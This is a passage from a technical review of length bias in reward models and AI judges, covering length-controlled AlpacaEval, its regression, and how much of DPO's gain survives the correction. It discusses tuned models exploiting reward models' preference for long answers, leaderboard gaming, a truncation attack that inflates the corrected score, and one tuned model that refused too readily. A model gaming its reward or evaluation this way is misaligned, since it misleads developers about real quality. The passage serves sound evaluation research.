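Reward models have since changed more than the method has. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of within-prompt correlation between reward and length for five reward models, four of them close to the best available. On general instructions, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to +0.17, and it was highest for the oldest model, which is built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72. The two studies used different prompts and answering models, which may explain part of the drop. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward rises little with length beyond about 100 tokens. The supervised answers on WebGPT and RLCD averaged 100 and 59 tokens, in the range where extra length raises reward most.

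In some newer reward models, the preference for long answers has reversed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same five models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct one of ordinary length (171 words on average) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but well with the padded ones, so its scores mostly reflected length. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers than with the ordinary ones, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

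Tuning lengthens answers less when the reward model no longer rewards length much. Lamparth and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of the newer reward models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The average answer grew from 192 to 204 tokens, though a training limit of 256 tokens left it little room to grow.

Other recent work still reports strong growth in length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO's answers climbed towards the maximum length during training, much as they had on Stack. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO doubled the length of answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with an AI judge. The same paper also has the clearest counterexample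 to the idea that gains require longer answers. With a reward adjusted for length, a type of correction covered in a later section, the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while the answers stayed about the same length, at 1,178 tokens. This is not a gain over supervised tuning, however, because training started from the released model, which had already been post-trained.

Shorter answers can also beat longer ones when both models have gone through reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model with two reward models, one trained with written human critiques and the other on the final choices alone. Answers from the model tuned with the critique-trained reward model were shorter, yet they won 52% of comparisons and lost 39% on average across the judge models. The comparison has no supervised baseline, but the result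 is hard to explain if the judges mainly reward length.

Unlike Llama-7B, many newer models write a reasoning trace before the answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one such model, describes responses that grew rapidly during preference tuning, mostly in the trace, although the reward model scored only the final answer. A reward model's bias toward long text can't explain that growth, and the growth can't sway a judge who sees only the answer. Total token counts therefore overstate how much length could affect a win rate. The Qwen3-8B figures may include trace text too, since the paper reporting them describes a model that first expands its reasoning and later compresses it.

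Singhal's length penalty mostly failed on Llama-7B. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Miao and others tried it again on three newer models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, with a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the penalised model still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the model refused too readily. Controlling length alone did not make the reward a good guide to quality.

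None of these papers reruns the length-only reward. The newer reward models track length weakly, so a token count would probably reproduce less of the gain than it did on Llama-7B, but this is a guess. Testing it would take little compute by current standards, since each of Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs took about 32 GPU hours.

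## Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Most teams that tune models can't afford to collect new human votes, as the summarisation studies did, or to do new training runs, as the length-only reward required. Instead, they ask an AI judge to compare a new model's answers with another model's on a fixed set of prompts. Dubois and colleagues added a length correction to AlpacaEval, one such benchmark, and many papers on preference tuning now report the resulting length-controlled win rate.

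### The benchmark and its judge

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions from five earlier test sets, mostly simple requests in English. An AI judge compares the evaluated model's answer to each instruction with a stored answer from a baseline model. The two answers appear in random order, so position favours neither. In the first version, from 2023, the baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the judge was GPT-4. Version 2.0, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo in both roles. The judge picks the better answer with a single token, and the win rate is the average probability it assigns to the evaluated model's answer, instead of a count of votes. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a full run costs less than $10, while 1,000 human comparisons cost the developers $300.

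To test how well an AI judge could stand in for people, the developers collected four human judgements on each of about 650 pairs of answers. One rater agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. The GPT-4 judge from the first version agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, and a rule that always picks the longer answer did so 62.2% of the time. When the answers differed by more than 30 characters, the human raters chose the longer one 64% of the time, the GPT-4 judge 68%, and a judge running on Llama 3 70B 79%. The documentation recommends judges that choose the longer answer less than 70% of the time.

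The developers at first did not correct for length because people showed nearly the same preference. They began correcting for it after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, where model builders could exploit the preference in ways that Dubois and colleagues thought human raters would probably not have rewarded. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that, among 13-billion-parameter models compared with text-davinci-003, win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer.

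Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model could change its score through length alone. They gave six models the instructions in three forms: unchanged, with a request to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates in per cent, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
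|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Against its own standard answers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% with an added sentence telling it to be concise and 64.3% with one telling it to be detailed. The request for detail also moved Claude 2.1 above Mixtral and the older GPT-4, which were given the unchanged instructions.

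### The regression

The correction answers a hypothetical question: what would the win rate be if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's? Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For an instruction $x$, a model $m$ and the baseline $b$, the predicted probability that the model's answer wins is

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

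The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns log odds into a probability. The model term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much extra length helps this model with this judge. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ coefficients measure how strongly each model responds to it. The instruction term makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation between prompts (for example, the baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks), but it doesn't remove any bias.

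The regression divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so the bonus for length is capped. The bonus is 0.76 of the maximum for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. Answers of equal length get no bonus, because the formula doesn't subtract the average difference.

OpenAI's summarisation regression had a single length coefficient for all models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model its own $\phi$, so 100 extra words can help one model more than another. The coefficient can also be negative. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models give long answers lower scores, and with such a judge the correction would raise a long-winded model's score.

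A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard, with the $\psi$ difference set to one, first estimates the difficulty of each instruction. A separate regression for each model then estimates its $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from its own 805 comparisons, with the difficulties held fixed, so adding a new model leaves the older scores unchanged. With 128 models, there are about 103,000 comparisons for 1,189 parameters, which is ample overall, but each model's three coefficients rest on 805 comparisons. Dubois and colleagues limit overfitting with five-fold cross-validation and regularisation (a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero).

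For the final score, they set the length term to zero and average the prediction over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_x}}, \qquad s_x = (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x + (\theta_m - \theta_b)$$

The sum runs over the 805 instructions, and $s_x$ is what remains of the log odds without the length term.

Suppose, ignoring the instruction term, that a tuned model has a model term of −0.4 and its answers are 1.1 standard deviations longer than the baseline's. With $\phi = 0.5$, the length contribution is $0.5 \times \tanh(1.1)$, or +0.4. The two terms cancel, so the raw win rate is 50%. Without the length contribution, the log odds are −0.4 and the controlled win rate is 40%. A model with the same model term, but whose answers are short enough to make the length contribution −0.4, would have a raw win rate of 31% and the same controlled rate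 of 40%. Claude 3 Opus is close to this second case. Its answers averaged 1,388 characters against the baseline's 2,049, and the correction raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%.

Most models on the leaderboard wrote shorter answers than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, so the correction raises most scores. For these models, the length-controlled win rate estimates how they would do with longer answers than they usually write. The estimate depends on the minority of prompts where a model's answers came close to the baseline's length, and it will be inaccurate if those prompts are unusual in ways that the instruction term doesn't capture.

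Whether the length correction raises or lowers a model's win rate also depends on the baseline. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, scored a DPO model against GPT-4 and against its own supervised starting point. The correction raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 11.2% to 12.8%, but lowered its win rate against the supervised model from 78.7% to 63.3%. For the second comparison, they report standard errors of 1.3 points for the raw rate and 0.3 for the controlled rate. Both rates use the same judgements, so the smaller error probably reflects only how the predictions vary between prompts and omits the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

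### Effect on scores and ranks

For GPT-4 Turbo, the range under the three prompts narrowed from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Over all the models tested, the standard deviation between prompts, relative to the size of the score, fell from about 25% to 10%. (The documentation gives 21% and 6%.)

The correction reduced Mixtral's range from 10.9 points to 0.7, but the older GPT-4's only from 13.8 to 12.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range rose slightly, to 6.2 points. Because its scores roughly doubled, the variation fell in relative terms but remained substantial. The correction may be incomplete for these models, or asking for detail may improve answers in ways that would win votes at any length. Three prompts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

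Proprietary models moved up the ranking because many of them write short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest losses were among open models tuned with RLHF. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, which also used the best of 16 samples for each answer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Two other preference-tuned models near the top, built on Mistral and Yi-34B, also lost eight places each. All three wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the length bias, since their developers could have been optimising for AlpacaEval.

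Correcting for length lowered these models' raw win rates of 31% to 35% by two to five points, so length accounts for only a small part of their score against GPT-4 Turbo. The drop doesn't measure length's share of their gain from preference tuning, because the correction would also have changed the scores of the supervised models they started from.

### The truncation attack and other corrections

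Any correction for length can be gamed in new ways. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, truncating nearly all of them to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the truncated answers lost and the equal-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

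As a defence, they added a weak regularisation penalty on $\phi$, so that the model term accounts for poor results before the length term does. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They found no noticeable effect on models that had not been manipulated.

The same error could occur without any attempt to cheat. If a model gives up on hard questions with one-line replies, it loses those comparisons because it failed to answer, but the correction may attribute part of the loss to length. The instruction term helps only if the same questions were also hard for the other models.

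The paper compares the controlled rate with two alternatives proposed by others. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on prompts where it wrote the longer answer and its win rate on prompts where it wrote the shorter one. If a model's answer is longer on only ten of the 805 prompts, those ten prompts determine half its score. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length.

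| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation under verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate was the easiest to game by truncating answers, because an attacker needs only a handful of good long answers to fill one of its two groups. Length normalisation resisted truncation better than the regression used for length control, but its result no longer behaves like a win rate, as the regression's still does. Dubois and colleagues preferred the length-controlled rate for this reason and because it estimates a defined quantity, the direct effect.

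### What agreement with Chatbot Arena proves

The main evidence for the correction is that it brings AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the correction raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (bootstrap p = 0.07). The raw score already agreed closely with Arena, so there was little room for improvement.

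A more basic objection is that Arena's voters probably favour long answers, as AlpacaEval's crowd workers did. Arena later introduced its own correction for style. If Arena's rankings contain some length bias, the score that agrees with them best will have the same amount of bias. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than the voters did, and that the correction moved the scores in the right direction, but it can't show whether the correction went too far or not far enough.

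Dubois and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling Arena a "silver standard" and noting that its users may focus on surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factuality. They justify using it by saying that no larger public evaluation by people existed.

Rank correlation is also a weak test of whether a benchmark can measure how much preference tuning gains, because a benchmark can rank 38 models of very different strength correctly and still misjudge the gap between a supervised model and its tuned copy. In the paper's comparison of three judges, five models kept the same order under each judge, but Mistral Large scored 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5% when it judged its own answers.

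### Comparison with human votes

Hu and colleagues compared the length-controlled win rate with human judgments. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to give concise answers, detailed answers, and "quality enhancement" answers, for which the prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical responses. Human raters and the AI judge then compared these with the model's standard answers.

They also proposed an alternative benchmark, AdapAlpaca, which controls length before the judge sees the answers. GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each answer with the reference in the same band. All figures in the table are win rates in per cent.

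| Style of answer | Human raters | AI judge, raw | AI judge, length-controlled | Human raters, matched length | AI judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The raw win rate was within about five points of the human win rate in every row, while the length-controlled rate was off by 24 points for the concise answers and 17 for the quality-enhancement answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the comparison is unreliable because length does influence human preferences.

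The first three columns don't support that conclusion on their own. The controlled rate estimates what the judge would prefer at equal length, but the human raters in the first column saw answers of unequal length. If people prefer longer answers, a correction that works should give different results from theirs. The human votes at matched length are a better comparison, and the controlled rate differs from them by 5.6 points for concise answers, 1.9 for detailed ones and 9.5 for quality enhancement.

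Even this comparison is imperfect. The length bands are wide, so a 60-word answer can face a 190-word reference, which may partly explain why concise answers still lost about 70% of the time. The matched references also vary with the length of the model's answer, whereas the regression always predicts the win rate at the baseline's length. Even so, the controlled rate shows no gain from a prompt that people preferred by two to one, and the 9.5-point gap suggests that it undervalues longer answers that are also better.

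In the human study, GPT-4 Turbo mostly shared the raters' preference for the detailed answers, though it exaggerated that preference by about four points. The length bias of AI judges may therefore be a mistake that people also make, or it may reflect the value of fuller answers, in which case correcting for it removes something that users want.

### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Papers on preference tuning differ in how they report the controlled rate. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports it alone, on the grounds that it "correlates best with Chatbot Arena", while *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both the raw and controlled rates. Reporting both is more informative. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the methods tested raised a small model's raw win rate, but many lowered its controlled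 rate, which the raw rate alone would have hidden. The best method scored about 36% raw and 17% controlled.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares a model tuned on GPT-4o's preferences with one tuned on preferences set by a simple rule based on model size. The GPT-4o version did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the paper suggests that the length correction penalised it because its answers were about 200 characters longer. That is possible, but the regression removes only the advantage that this model's longer answers appeared to gain with the judge, not a fixed amount per character. The low score may therefore mean that the model's answers were weaker at equal length, or that the regression attributed the benefit of useful content to length.

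The method has spread to other tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same regression to evaluate personalised answers. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations. There the controlled and raw win rates agree within one or two points, as expected, since the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. The paper uses the raw rate for its smaller comparisons because the controlled rate needs about 400 items.

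Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from a software vendor, calls the leaderboard stale as of October 2026. The leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the same date for the repository's latest change. The top entry is an adversarial one, built to show that the leaderboard can be gamed.

Ordinary submissions near the top also suggest that developers had learned to write for this particular judge. A tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters has a controlled rate of 76.7%, while the much larger GPT-4o led an earlier snapshot with 57.5%. The snapshots aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Length doesn't explain it, because the Gemma model's raw rate was almost the same, at 77.8%. Zhao and colleagues, who used AlpacaEval to choose between training methods, raised the controlled rate of Llama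 3 8B from 22.9% to 51.7%, level with GPT-4 Turbo. People might not rate those two models as equals.

Teams can no longer rerun the original benchmark either. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4 Turbo version used as the judge, according to a user's post in the thread *Deprecation notice* on the company's developer forum. AlpacaEval has offered GPT-4.1 as a judge since August 2025, but scores from the two judges are not comparable, according to Klu.

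## Supervised and DPO models before and after the length correction

Several developers have released both a supervised model and the copy they tuned from it with DPO, so the two models differ only in the preference stage. Comparing their raw win rates gives the gain from that stage, and comparing their length-controlled win rates estimates the gain at equal length.

### Tülu 2

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team first did supervised tuning on Meta's Llama 2 at three sizes, using about 326,000 examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs based on GPT-4's ratings of the answers. The table shows each model's raw win rate before and after DPO on the first version of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

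| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| Gain in log odds | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Answer length (characters) | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (%) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
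| TydiQA (F1) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions one at a time. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and TydiQA is a set of questions in several languages about passages given to the model.

DPO raised the win rate at every model size and left MMLU almost unchanged. In percentage points, the gain shrinks from 11.2 to 8.5 as the models grow, but only because the larger models were already close to 100%. In log odds, the gain grows with model size, as do the increase in answer length (15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B) and the gain on MT-Bench. Because all three rise together across only three models, these figures can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

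The 7B model is the most informative case because its odds of winning doubled while its answers grew by only 15%. Length would need a very large effect to explain the whole gain. However, the model's MT-Bench score did not change. MT-Bench is a coarse test, though, and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that it separates tuning methods poorly.

Ivison and colleagues copied their DPO recipe from Zephyr-Beta, another open model. Zephyr-Beta's answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice as many as those of the 7B Tülu model after DPO, but its win rate was only about one point higher (86.3%). The two models have different bases, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the extra 1,300 characters don't seem to have raised the win rate much.

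Among the other tests, the largest change is the fall in TydiQA scores. Ivison and colleagues attribute it to mostly English training data. Longer answers may also have contributed, because extra words lower an F1 score, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The score fell by 1.9 points at 7B, where answers grew least, and by 13.5 and 17.8 points at the larger sizes.

### How to compute the corrected gain

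The Tülu 2 paper predates the length-controlled win rate. Meng and colleagues give the raw rate, the controlled rate and the average length for several models before and after DPO. Their paper proposes a variant of DPO called SimPO, and DPO is one of the methods it competes with. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where many of these models win less than a fifth of the time. Percentage points are a poor unit that close to zero, so it is better to compare log odds. If $w$ is a win rate, the gain from DPO is

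$$G = \ln\frac{w_{\text{DPO}}}{1-w_{\text{DPO}}} - \ln\frac{w_{\text{SFT}}}{1-w_{\text{SFT}}}$$

The share of the gain that remains after the length correction is $G$ computed from the controlled win rates, divided by $G$ computed from the raw win rates. For example, DPO raised the raw win rate of a supervised Mistral 7B from 6.2% to 12.5%, or from −2.72 to −1.95 in log odds, a gain of 0.77. The controlled win rate rose from 8.4% to 15.1%, or from −2.39 to −1.73 in log odds, a gain of 0.66. The remaining share is 0.66/0.77, or 86%.

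| Model before DPO | Length (characters) | Raw win rate (%) | Controlled win rate (%) | Raw gain in log odds (points) | Controlled gain in log odds (points) | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 914 → 1,477 | 6.2 → 12.5 | 8.4 → 15.1 | 0.77 (6.3) | 0.66 (6.7) | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 1,082 → 1,585 | 4.6 → 15.5 | 6.2 → 18.2 | 1.34 (10.9) | 1.21 (12.0) | 91% |
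| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,676 → 1,808 | 14.7 → 24.9 | 17.1 → 26.8 | 0.65 (10.2) | 0.57 (9.7) | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, first run | 1,920 → 1,883 | 25.3 → 37.9 | 26.0 → 40.3 | 0.59 (12.6) | 0.65 (14.3) | 111% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, second run | 1,920 → 2,000 | 25.3 → 47.5 | 26.0 → 48.2 | 0.98 (22.2) | 0.97 (22.2) | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 1,571 → 1,900 | 38.1 → 70.4 | 51.1 → 66.9 | 1.35 (32.3) | 0.66 (15.8) | 49% |

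Only the first two rows start from a purely supervised model. Meng and colleagues trained those models on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 dialogues, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. The other rows start from finished assistants released by Mistral, Meta and Google. These may already have had preference tuning, so the gain in those rows may come from an additional round rather than the first.

In the Gemma row, the scores before tuning come from Meng and colleagues, and the scores after DPO come from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). Both papers also scored a Gemma model tuned with SimPO, and their figures differ by less than a point, so the scores in this row are probably comparable.

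For the two purely supervised models, 86% and 91% of the gain remains after the length correction. These shares are rough because Meng and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.7 to 1.1 points for each raw win rate in those rows, which makes the raw gains uncertain by about 0.2 in log odds. Some of that error cancels out in the ratio because the raw and controlled gains use the same judgements.

DPO's gain over both supervised models is larger in percentage points after the correction, but this doesn't mean that length was holding DPO back. All four models write shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, so the correction raises all four scores. For Mistral, it adds 0.33 to the log odds of the supervised model and 0.22 to those of the DPO model. The supervised model's adjustment is larger, as expected, but the same increase in log odds adds more points at the DPO model's 12% than at the supervised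 model's 6%. Only the 0.11 difference between the two adjustments counts as length's contribution to the gain.

### Where length hardly changed

DPO lengthened the answers of the supervised Mistral by 62% and those of Mistral Instruct by only 8%. Much of this difference comes from the preference pairs. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answer tends to be longer. For the Instruct models, Meng and colleagues had the model write five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They report that the preferred and rejected answers in Mistral Instruct's pairs were about equally long, so there was little length preference to learn.

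The first Llama 3 Instruct run is the best evidence in the table that DPO can raise win rates without lengthening answers. Its answers became slightly shorter, yet its raw win rate rose from 25.3% to 37.9%. On Arena-Hard, the same model rose from 22.3% to 32.6% with answers 11% shorter. The surviving share of 111% is unsurprising because the correction moves scores a little in either direction, and this run had almost no length effect to remove.

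Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) drops DPO's comparison with the supervised model and adds a supervised loss. Trained from the same Mistral Instruct model on the same kind of pairs, CPO produced 3,245 characters per answer, almost twice the original length. Its raw win rate was higher than DPO's (28.8% against 24.9%), but its length-controlled rate was lower (23.8% against 26.8%). By the calculation above, about half of CPO's gain remains after the length correction (0.42 of 0.85). The share that remains depends heavily on how much longer the tuned model's answers are than the starting model's.

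### Two estimates against a third model

The corrected gain is the difference between two estimated win rates, each against GPT-4 Turbo. The supervised and DPO models were not compared with each other directly. In the terms of the first section, the gain is close to a controlled direct effect, with length fixed at about 2,050 characters. The supervised Mistral's answers average 914 characters, so its controlled rate is an estimate for answers more than twice as long as it normally writes.

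If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across all three models, the gain can be converted into a direct win rate. For Llama 3, a corrected gain of 1.21 means the DPO model would beat its supervised version about 77% of the time at equal length, compared with 79% before the correction. The conversion is approximate because it ignores that win rates average over easy and hard prompts.

The correction may also be too weak for models that rarely win. A 4.6% win rate on 805 prompts is only about 37 wins, which gives the regression little data for estimating the effect of length. The penalty that guards against truncated answers also pulls the length coefficient towards zero. The adjustments in the table are consistent with this. Gemma's untuned answers were 23% shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and the correction raised its log odds by 0.53. The supervised Mistral's answers were 55% shorter, but the correction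 raised its log odds by only 0.33. Length may instead matter less when an answer is far worse than its rival, but a poorly estimated coefficient would produce the same pattern.

The one direct comparison supports this. When Lu and colleagues scored a DPO model against its own supervised starting point, the correction lowered the gain from 1.31 to 0.55 in log odds (a win rate of 78.7% to 63.3%), so 42% of it remained. The two models were closer in strength to each other than either is to GPT-4 Turbo, so the regression had plenty of wins and losses to fit. This is a single experiment, but it comes closer to what the surviving share is meant to measure than the estimates of 86% and 91%, which look too high in comparison.

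In the Gemma row, about half of the gain remains after the correction, mostly because the untuned model's win rate rises from 38.1% to 51.1%. The DPO model's win rate falls by only 3.5 points. This drop is a little odd, since the DPO model's average answer is still shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. But the regression caps large differences in length, so a few very short answers can pull the average down without changing the correction much.

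### The training recipe matters more than the correction

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, followed Meng and colleagues' general set-up with three model families and found much smaller gains. The table shows their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model before DPO | Length (tokens) | Controlled win rate (%) | Gain in log odds |
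|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, supervised | 220 → 266 | 6.56 → 6.70 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 167 → 235 | 8.40 → 12.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2 7B, supervised | 173 → 204 | 7.62 → 10.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 → 487 | 23.46 → 25.52 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 → 393 | 38.28 → 40.21 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 → 437 | 34.09 → 35.63 | 0.07 |

DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by 8% to 41%, and four of the six gained about two points or less after the length correction. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the corrected gain is 1.9 points here and 14.3 in Meng and colleagues' first run. Without raw rates for the same models, we can't compute what share of the original gain remains after the correction, but a corrected gain of about two points or less leaves little to attribute to content.

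Two differences in training probably account for most of the gap. Liu and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback's ready-made answers, while Meng and colleagues had each Instruct model generate its own. Meng and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate and $\beta$ for every method, whereas Liu and colleagues used one setting throughout. The judges also differed, and the controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct before any DPO is 38.3% in Liu and colleagues' table, 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' and 22.9% in Zhao and colleagues'. Comparing a DPO model in one paper with a supervised model in another can therefore introduce an error larger than the whole effect of DPO, which is why the Gemma row above needed a check.

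Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of training. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled rate of 38.0% after one pass over the preference data and 43.7% after three passes with the settings adjusted again, while its average answer grew from 1,989 to 2,284 characters. The raw rate rose by 6.6 points and the controlled rate by 5.7, so most of the benefit of further training also remains after the correction. Changing the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 3 70B had a larger effect, raising the one-pass model's controlled rate from 38.0% to 55.5%.

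These models date from 2023 and 2024, and all but the 70B version of Tülu 2 have at most 13 billion parameters. Even the 2026 paper in the Gemma row used models from 2024. Newer pairs are available. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on the published supervised versions of OLMo 2, Apertus and SmolLM3, among others, and scored the models on 14 tests with checkable answers instead of by a judge's preferences. Repeating the calculation above on those pairs would need only a cheap AlpacaEval run for each model.

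### What the correction leaves in

The corrected win rate still includes any advantage that isn't tied to length, such as the appeal of headings, lists and a confident tone. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so the length coefficient probably captures some of the effect of formatting, but a model that learns to format its answers more attractively without making them longer keeps the full benefit.

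In an example from Meng and colleagues' appendix, the DPO version of Mistral, asked how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite, gave a flat list of six signs. The SimPO version grouped similar advice under three headings with bullet points, and Meng and colleagues considered it better because it was easier to read. Many readers would agree, and for them the formatting is a real improvement.

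In the other example, the models were asked what language people speak in Argentina. A SimPO model built on the supervised Llama 3 answered correctly in one sentence. The version built on Llama 3 Instruct added a numbered list of features of Argentine Spanish, and Meng and colleagues present its answer as better formatted and more detailed. But one item on the list says that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" with a "sh" sound, which belongs to "ll" and "y". A judge that favours structure and detail would probably still prefer the answer with the list.

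If the training labels and the judge reflect similar preferences, that can also raise a model's win rate even after the length correction. GPT-4's ratings shaped UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 models judged most of the comparisons in this section. Between the two Llama 3 Instruct runs, Meng and colleagues changed only the reward model that labelled the pairs, and the DPO model's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% with answers just 6% longer. The new reward model may have picked better answers, or its preferences may have been closer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo can't show which explanation is right.

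Meng and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, after SimPO tuning, so the improvement did not appear only in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. However, SimPO is a different method from DPO, and Arena voters may also favor well-formatted answers.

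## Style control on Chatbot Arena

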